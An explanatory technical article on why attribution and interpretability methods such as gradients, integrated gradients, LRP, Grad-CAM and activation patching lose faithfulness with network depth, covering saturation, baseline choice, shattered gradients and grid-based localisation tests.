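# Why attribution methods become unreliable at some network depths

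## What attribution methods measure and where depth enters

An attribution method scores how much each input feature or internal component contributed to one output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the output may be the score for the class "dog", and the features are the image's pixels. For a language model, the output may be the probability of the next word, and the features are the words of the prompt. Developers use these scores to debug wrong predictions and look for biases, such as a classifier's reliance on the background instead of the animal. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to internal components and to training examples. Attribution to training examples concerns how training shaped the model, while the other two concern how the trained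 model processes one input, layer by layer.

### Layers, activations and the gradient

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To obtain the activation of neuron $j$, the network multiplies each activation $x_i$ of the layer before by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $f$ to the sum:

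$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j).$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output. Papers that mention "top" or "deeper" layers usually mean late ones.

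The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input or an activation changes by a very small amount. If raising a pixel by 0.001 raises the "dog" score by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 2. Computers obtain all these rates at once by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works backwards. Between neighbouring layers the rate is $w_{ji}\,f'(z_j)$, the weight times the slope of $f$ at that point. Over several layers the rates multiply along each path, and the products for all paths between two neurons add up. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

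$$\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\Big(\prod w_p \prod f'(z)_p\Big).$$

Every additional layer therefore puts one more weight and one more slope into each product and multiplies the number of paths. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a million paths join a single input to a single output.

### Where the simplest scores are exact

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the two simplest attribution methods with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient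 by the value of the input, attributes 105,000 dollars of this to the first investment and 10,000 to the second. This reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity while gradient × input measures contribution compared with having invested nothing.

Both attributions are exact for this model. The gradient predicts the effect of a change of any size, so withdrawing 400 dollars from the second investment reduces the output by 4,000 dollars. The gradient × input scores add up to the output, and each score equals the loss from setting its investment to zero.

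Depth alone does not change this. If the second investment first doubles and then grows fivefold, one layer becomes two, but the chain rule multiplies 2 by 5 and gives the same 10. A stack of linear layers is itself a linear function, however many layers it has, so depth can make attribution unreliable only in combination with nonlinearity.

In a nonlinear layer, the slope $f'(z_j)$ depends on the current activations, so the gradient describes the network only near the current input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives this from Taylor's theorem. When the input moves from $x$ to $y$, the output changes by the gradient times the step, plus an error that is negligible only when the step is very small. Deleting a word or blacking out an object changes the input too much for this error to be negligible.

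Attribution scores cannot always match the effect of removing features both individually and together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1. Gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1, which matches each single removal, but the scores add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both. Integrated gradients, which uses the average gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, gives each feature a score of ½. These scores have the right total but are wrong for each single removal. No pair of scores fits all three removals. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved for the methods they studied that the scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features if and only if the model behaves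 linearly.

Gradient × input is still a useful point of reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on a sufficiently smooth model, any attribution that meets three common axioms equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, so methods that meet the axioms can differ only in how they handle the nonlinear part.

### The parts of a transformer

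Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. There is one such vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer $l$ updates it in two steps, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets out in essentially this form:

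$$X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = X^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}\big(\text{LN}(X^{(l-1)})\big),$$
$$X^{(l)} = X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LN}(X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)})\big).$$

The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over that position and the ones before it. It applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions, sums them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. This moves information between tokens. The model computes the proportions afresh for every input, so they are not weights in the sense used above. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

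LN stands for normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while models such as Llama 2 leave out the subtraction (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The divisor depends on the vector, so normalisation is nonlinear too. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary.

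Because the update rule adds each block's output to the residual stream, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all blocks so far. The backward signal can also skip any block by following the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues analyze a simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, and find four paths from input to output: one past both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. A transformer's backward signal therefore travels along both short and long paths, and GPT-3, with its 96 layers, has an enormous number of them.

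### Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also runs backwards from the output, but it divides up a quantity instead of multiplying slopes. It begins with the output score and hands each neuron's share $R_j$ back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{ji'}}\,R_j.$$

If a neuron has a share of 12 and received contributions of 3 and 1, LRP sends 9 back to the first source and 3 to the second. Under this principle, called conservation, the total should stay the same from layer to layer. In practice, LRP is a family of such rules. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) explains that a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and that this constant absorbs some of the total.

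Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers hold stacks of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of activations that shows how strongly one pattern occurs at each location in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map, sums the maps using these averages as weights, and sets negative values in the result to zero. Users normally apply it to the last convolutional layer, where the maps are coarse, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

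Activation patching changes the network's internal state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which one run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris" and a second on "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two cases. Researchers either repeat the procedure over many layers and positions, which requires one run for each patch, or use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients with less computation.

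### Three meanings of depth

A claim that an attribution method fails "at depth" can refer to the reading layer, the layer whose activations receive the scores. It can also refer to the backward distance, the number of layers the backward signal crosses from the output to the reading layer. Or it can refer to weight dependence, which describes which layers' weights affect the scores.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, offer a simple way to keep the first two apart from the size of the network. They cut the full network at a chosen layer into two parts,

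$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}},$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ turns the input into the activations at that layer and $f_{\text{explain}}$ turns those activations into the output. The attribution method then treats $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ as if it were the input. For a gradient at the pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network. For Grad-CAM in its usual place, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers and only the classification head, the short final part that produces the class scores, is left to explain. In VGG19, an image classifier, that puts 16 convolutional layers on the unexplained side.

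Attributing an output to a late layer's activations means explaining only the part of the network after that layer, which Rao and colleagues regard as a much easier task than explaining the whole network. They argue that a comparison between methods is fair only at the same layer. Scores for late activations also don't explain how the early layers produced those activations. Displaying the scores as a heatmap over the image requires assuming that each position in the late layer still corresponds to the same position in the image.

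An attribution method's scores can depend on the weights of layers that its backward signal never reaches. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer sends no backward signal through the earlier layers, but its scores depend on their weights because those weights produced the feature maps. A backward signal can also cross layers whose weights don't affect how it is distributed. If a backward rule always divided a neuron's share equally among its inputs, its signal would cross every layer down to the pixels, but the weights could affect only the size of the output score at the start, not how the rule distributed it.

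| Method | Reading layer | Layers the backward signal crosses | How weights enter the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | Input | All | Through the products along each path, and through the slopes |
| Gradient × activation at layer $l$ | $l$ | Those after $l$ | Later weights through the gradient, earlier ones through the activations |
| Grad-CAM, usual placement | Last convolutional layer | Classification head | Head through the gradient, earlier layers through the feature maps |
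| LRP to the input | Input | All | Depends on the rule |
| Activation patching at layer $l$ | $l$ | None | Through the forward runs |

### Faithfulness without a ground truth

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what the network computes. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well the scores match human expectations. For example, if a classifier relied on the grass in a photo of a dog, a heatmap that neatly covered the dog would be plausible but unfaithful, and a messier one that covered the grass would be more faithful.

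Usually there are no true scores to check an attribution against. When a heatmap highlights something odd, the method may be wrong or the network may really depend on that feature, and Ancona and colleagues point out that the two cases are hard to tell apart. More fundamentally, the product example above suggests that a nonlinear function may have no single correct set of scores. Methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

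Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness by intervention. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, or, as Ancona and colleagues did, they remove random subsets of features and check how well the summed scores correlate with the change in output. The result can depend on how many features are removed. On an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time, changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients produced the larger change. Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the output may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the removed features.

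Some experiments are designed so that part of the correct attribution is known. Rao and colleagues placed four images in a grid and gave each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three images. Any credit a method assigns to an image that isn't connected to the head being explained must be wrong, but the test cannot show how credit should be distributed within the connected image.

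Researchers often use activation patching as the standard of comparison for internal components, since it measures a real change in the output. However, it misses some effects when they patch only one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the connections between sites are affine (linear plus a constant). In that case, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. A gradient-based score that agrees with single-site patching may miss the same effects.

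A measurement of faithfulness applies only to a particular test, reading layer and backward distance. The accuracy of attribution methods varies with network depth, and different methods are less accurate at different depths. The questions are why this happens and how much we can conclude when a method traces an output all the way back to its input.

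## Saturation: when an important input has almost no gradient

A feature is saturated once it has had its full effect on the output. Changing it slightly then does almost nothing, so its gradient is close to zero however much the feature mattered. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope falls from 5 to $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$. At $x = 1$, gradient × input is therefore 0.034, about 3% of the actual effect.

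Two inputs can also make each other redundant. The function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ equals 1 at the point (1, 1), and both gradients there are zero because the sum is above the cap. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives both inputs a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

A network can compute this function with a single ReLU neuron:

$$\min(x_1 + x_2, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

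At (0, 0) the neuron's activation is 1 and the output is 0. At (1, 1) the neuron receives −1, so its activation is 0 and the output is 1. The fall in activation caused the whole rise in the output, but the neuron's slope at (1, 1) is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that a neuron can carry information even where its gradient is zero. It proposes DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the neuron's input has changed by −2 and its activation by −1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, ½, instead of the slope of 0 that backpropagation would use, so each input receives a score of ½.

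### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, proposed a remedy that needs only ordinary gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

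Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. The scores add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This follows from the chain rule. When $\alpha$ increases by a tiny amount $d\alpha$, each feature moves by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$, and the output changes by the sum of each move times that feature's gradient. Adding up these changes from baseline to input gives the total change in the output.

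For $1 - e^{-5x}$ with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.993, which equals the change in the output. For $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, the sum of the inputs along the path is $2\alpha$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so each input receives an attribution of 0.5.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average, typically over 20 to 300 points. With a zero baseline and a single point at the actual input, the formula becomes gradient × input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is the same calculation, so saturation can affect it too.

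### How a flat layer blocks the layers before it

If all the neurons in one layer are on flat parts of their activation functions, the backward signal is multiplied by a slope near zero on every path through that layer. The gradient then almost vanishes for all earlier layers but is unaffected for later ones.

Several mildly saturated layers can together have the same effect. Suppose a network applies $1 - e^{-5x}$ three times in a row, starting from $x = 1$. The final output is 0.993, and setting the input of any of the three layers to zero would lower it to 0, so all three inputs matter equally. But the gradient is 0.035 at the input of the third layer, 0.0012 at the input of the second and 0.00004 at the input of the first. The gradient understates an input's importance more the further that input is from the output, even though each layer computes the same function.

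A residual connection limits this loss but does not remove the error. If a layer computes $x + f(x)$ with the same $f$, the gradient at $x = 1$ is 1.034, and almost all of it comes from the direct connection. The output actually changes by 1.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so the gradient misses nearly all of $f$'s contribution.

The output that a researcher chooses to explain can also saturate. Classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and the slope of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.994, the slope is about 0.006. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) therefore advises users to note whether they are explaining the logit or the probability. Attention heads also use a softmax, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*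 (2026) accounts for its nonlinearity by applying integrated gradients to single attention weights.

LRP's redistribution rule contains no slopes, so a neuron with a smooth, saturating function can still pass back its full share of the credit. This advantage disappears in ReLU networks because, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows, LRP reduces to gradient × input when all activation functions are piecewise linear. In the one-neuron network above, the ReLU neuron has an activation of 0 at (1, 1), so LRP assigns all the credit for the output of 1 to the constant term and none to the two inputs.

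### Saturation throughout an image classifier

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. In one example, Inception classified a photo as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels with the largest gradients were irrelevant to the prediction.

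They then multiplied all pixel values by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and recorded the response for 30 random images. The output rose and then levelled off for every image, usually near $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits levelled off as well, so the softmax could not be the only cause.

The activations of intermediate layers also nearly stopped changing. The researchers compared each layer's activations for the scaled image with those for the original, using the ordinary distance between the two vectors and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. At mixed5b, the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6. Over the last 40% of the path, the pixels became much brighter but the pattern of mixed5b's activations hardly changed.

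This result was surprising because saturation was known to hinder training, yet Inception was accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned them, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. If so, saturation is a normal result of successful training, and confident predictions are especially prone to it.

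Integrated gradients gave better results than plain gradients in this network. On 82 of 100 images, it placed a larger share of the scores inside a box people had drawn around the object. The average gain was only 8.4 percentage points, and this test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In an intervention test on 150 images, removing the pixels with the highest integrated gradients also lowered the class score more than removing those with the highest plain gradients.

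### A test on networks with known answers

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTMs by hand so that the relevant inputs were known in advance. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory through gates with values between 0 and 1. Hao's networks solved simple tasks on strings of symbols, and a single parameter controlled how saturated their units were.

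One network checked whether a string contained certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". In "accb", the relevant letters are "a" and "b". As Hao increased the saturation, the network's classifications stayed the same but the attribution scores changed, and gradient × input eventually gave every letter a score of zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores when the saturation parameter was eight times as large, but its heatmaps differed visibly between almost identical networks.

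Hao also removed letters in order of their scores until no relevant pair was left. Perfect scores would have required removing 42.7% of the string on average. Integrated gradients required removing 47.5%, LRP 64.3%, gradient × input 65.7% and a random order 96.1%.

LRP failed in a different way on a network that counted whether a string had more "a"s than "b"s. Each "a" raised a counter and each "b" lowered it, so all letters should have received scores of similar size. But when a string opened with equal numbers of both letters, the counter returned to zero. LRP assigns no credit to an activation of zero, so none reached the letters before that point. Hao tested this on 1,000 strings with such an opening. When the gates were only moderately saturated, the counter did not return exactly to zero, and LRP assigned no credit to the opening in only 0.2% of the strings. With strongly saturated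 gates, this figure rose to 99.8%, even though the network's accuracy improved from 90.1% to 100%.

On another task, the network had to predict the next closing bracket, which depends on the last bracket still open. LRP consistently highlighted that bracket, while occlusion did so only sometimes. The gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients were zero everywhere. Completeness means that exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the output differs between baseline and input. The output probably changed within a stretch of the path so short that it fell between the sampled points.

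All five methods failed on a fourth network, which detected the same letter pairs as the first but stored its progress as one of several discrete states. Gradient × input and LRP gave credit only to the last letter, and integrated gradients produced no recognisable pattern. Hao set the weights by hand to saturate the units, so these tests show how each method can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks.

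### When the flat part of the path dominates

Integrated gradients should get its scores mainly from the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani and colleagues tested this by splitting the path where the output had completed 90% of its change. They computed separate scores from the steep part before the split and the flat part after it. They call this method Split Integrated Gradients. By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in output.

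The individual scores from the flat part were nevertheless larger. Their overall size was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the steep part in Inception-v3, a later version of Inception. This is possible because the output stays flat if the pixels' contributions cancel. If one pixel contributes +3 and another −3, the output doesn't change, but both pixels appear important in the heatmap. The flat part also took up 72% of the path in Inception-v3.

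| Network | Share of the path before 90% of the change | Size of flat-part scores relative to steep-part scores | Faithfulness, steep part only | Faithfulness, flat part only | Faithfulness, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

Miglani and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels from highest score to lowest, and in the reverse order, and comparing how fast the output fell. A larger difference means the ranking better separates important from unimportant pixels. The steep part alone did best in all three networks, beating the whole path by 11% to 17%. Its pixel scores also changed less when the researchers added small perturbations to the image.

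A newer approach keeps the whole path but limits how much each step can contribute. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compute the score of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)},$$

where $\delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$. The weights $w_i^{(k)}$ depend on the squared gradients, are never negative and add up to 1 over all features. The scores from one step can therefore never exceed the change in output at that step, and large contributions that cancel out cannot arise. The price is that all features receive scores of the same sign at each step, so the method cannot show one feature raising the output while another lowers it.

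In a test on the vision transformer ViT-Base, Myana and colleagues restored pixels in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the model's confidence recovered. Their method scored 0.693, compared with 0.535 for integrated gradients. An older method that also weights each step by the change in output scored 0.692, so this weighting probably accounts for most of the gain. The new method's main advantage over the older one is much more stable attributions when the image changes slightly.

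Other ways of reducing noise can make saturation worse. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over many baselines sampled along the path. The paper proves that this is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the path, and that uniform sampling cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third. However, with uniform sampling the weight equals $\alpha$, the fraction of the distance from the baseline to the input, so the gradients near the input, which saturation affects, count most. For $1 - e^{-5x}$, the method gives a score of 0.19, while integrated gradients gives 0.993.

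### The choice of baseline and path

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how they are divided. For $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, the straight path from (0, 0) gives each input 0.5. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, because the output reaches its cap before $x_2$ changes. Both pairs of scores sum to 1. The straight path has the advantage of treating the inputs symmetrically, but dividing the scores this way is a convention, not a fact about the network.

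The baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the output is already 1 at the start, and both inputs receive a score of zero. In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, since $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even if the classifier relies on an object being black. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average-image baseline could flip the sign of most features' scores.

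*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that adds an image's dominant structures first and its details later, and it obtains cleaner maps than the straight-line path. Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful, and the two paths measure slightly different things about the same prediction.

### Saturation in language models

Sundararajan and colleagues found saturation in a small LSTM language model in 2016. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient score of "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it a far more plausible score of 0.66.

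Transformers have flat regions too. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from its state on one prompt to its state on another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Models with random weights did not behave this way, and the transitions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Both findings fit the idea that saturation results from successful learning. Because the output is nearly flat around each prompt, the gradient at either one contains little information about the difference between them.

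The usual baseline for integrated gradients works badly in language models, even though the method seems a natural remedy for saturation. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compared the method with gradient × input on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and two datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient × input was clearly better in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, integrated gradients was clearly better in one, and the two were nearly equal in five.

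In one example, Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of the path. Their baseline set every token's vector to zero, so at $\alpha = 0.01$ the input was almost empty and unlike any text the model had seen. The gradients there were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens, because attention heads tend to focus on the start of a text regardless of its content. These gradients dominated the average and hid the word that decided the prediction. The path avoided the flat region around the real input but passed through a region where the model's behaviour was meaningless.

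Researchers who search for circuits use a second real prompt as the baseline, which is a more natural choice. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is sufficient for a particular task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying a gradient by the difference in activation between an original prompt and an altered one. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along the straight line between the two activations. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection in GPT-2 and found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of this line. They measured only five points, so the boundaries are approximate, but the pattern matches the stable regions described above.

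Their method, EAP-GP, adapts the path to the model by moving the activation, at each step, in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the altered prompt. The path therefore tends to avoid regions where the output doesn't respond. Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods by keeping the highest-scoring 2.5% of connections in GPT-2 Small, about 800 of 32,491, and replacing the activations on all others with those from the altered prompt. A score of 100% means that the resulting circuit performs as well as the full model.

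| Method | Name task: performance kept | Year task: performance kept | Computing time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the name task, the model must identify which of two people receives something. In the year task, it completes a date range with a later year. The choice of path made a large difference in the name task but little in the year task, where a single gradient was enough. The experiments covered only GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

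EAP-GP also does not guarantee completeness. Its scores may not add up to the change in output, because it multiplies the average gradient along a curved path by the straight-line difference between the endpoints. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, even though a finer path should approximate an integral better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the altered prompt, so additional steps there add mostly noise.

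## Gradient noise and the loss of localisation towards the input

Even when saturation hasn't shrunk a gradient, the gradient can be uninformative because it changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. In heatmaps made from such gradients, high and low scores alternate from pixel to pixel, and much of the credit falls on parts of the image unrelated to the predicted class. The problem tends to get worse with more layers between the reading layer and the output.

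### How ReLU switches shatter the gradient

A ReLU neuron works like a switch, with a slope of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A ReLU network is therefore linear as long as no neuron switches, and its gradient jumps when one does. Additional layers can multiply the number of jumps. Take a layer with two ReLU neurons that computes

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

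As its input goes from 0 to 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2 and then falls back to 0 with a slope of −2. Two such layers produce two peaks with slopes of 4 and −4, and ten layers produce 512 peaks. The output still lies between 0 and 1, but the gradient at the first layer's input is either 1,024 or −1,024, and its sign flips roughly every 0.001. At the tenth layer's input, the gradient changes sign only once over the whole range.

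Real networks are less extreme, but random weights have a similar effect. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 into untrained networks with 200 ReLU neurons per layer and recorded the gradient at each number. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients were almost indistinguishable from white noise, in which each value is independent of the one before. The gradients of a 50-layer network with residual connections fell in between.

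Counting paths shows how fast the similarity between two inputs' gradients disappears. In a ReLU network, each path to the output adds the product of its weights to the gradient if every neuron on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, so the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. Any correlation between the two gradients therefore comes from paths that are active for both inputs.

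Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the $N$ neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both inputs, which is what coin flips would give. Over $L$ layers, $(N/2)^L$ paths are active for one input and $(N/4)^L$ for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio:

$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

Each additional layer halves the correlation. $L$ is the distance backward from the output, so gradients near the end of a deep network can still be similar when those at the input no longer are. The assumption describes typical pairs of inputs. Two almost identical images share more active neurons, so their gradients stay similar through more layers.

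A residual connection adds a path that is active for every input. Each layer then multiplies the gradient's variance by $1 + 1$ and the covariance between two gradients by $1 + \tfrac12$, so it multiplies their correlation by ¾ instead of ½.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's input to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over a batch of examples. It has opposite effects in the two kinds of network. In a plain 50-layer network without batch normalisation, most late neurons are either active for all inputs or inactive for all of them, so they don't shatter the gradient. Batch normalisation makes most neurons active for about half the inputs, which uses the nonlinearity more fully but also causes the halving at every layer.

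In a residual network, the variance of the running sum grows with each layer, and batch normalisation divides each block's input by a correspondingly larger number. Later blocks therefore add less and less compared with the direct connection, and the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Some designs also multiply each block's output by a constant $\beta$ of 0.1 to 0.3, which changes the rate to about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ when $L$ is large. The table gives the correlations from these formulas, except in the last two columns, which use the exact products from the proofs because the approximation is too high for small $\beta$.

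| Layers to the output | Plain network | Residual, no batch normalisation | Residual with batch normalisation, β = 1 | Residual with batch normalisation, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 50 | about 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

These rates hold for random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, but their analysis gives no estimate of how much remains in a trained network.

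Heatmaps are also noisy because taking a gradient amplifies fine detail. For example, the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so a ripple 100 times finer has a gradient 100 times as large. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) cites earlier work on a method called FORGrad, which traced the noise mainly to max-pooling and striding, two operations that convolutional networks use to shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the backward signal reaches only that one. Striding applies a filter only at some positions, such as every second one, which also makes the backward signal uneven.

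### Scoring localisation on a grid of images

Measuring what noise costs in a trained network requires inputs for which the right region is known. The grid pointing game (GridPG) provides them by combining images of different classes. In the version that Rao and colleagues used, four ImageNet photos form a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels. The network had classified each photo on its own with at least 99% confidence. The attribution method then explains the score of one of the four classes, and its localisation score is the share of positive credit that falls on the matching photo:

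$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the matching photo and $A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the positive scores add up to 30 in the matching photo and to 10, 5 and 5 in the others, the localisation score is 30/50 = 0.6. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the positive scores are in the matching photo, and is 0.25 when they are spread evenly across the four photos.

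GridPG assumes that the other three photos contain no evidence for the class, which is sometimes wrong. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed. A method that attributed the class score to both dogs would describe the network correctly but get a lower GridPG score.

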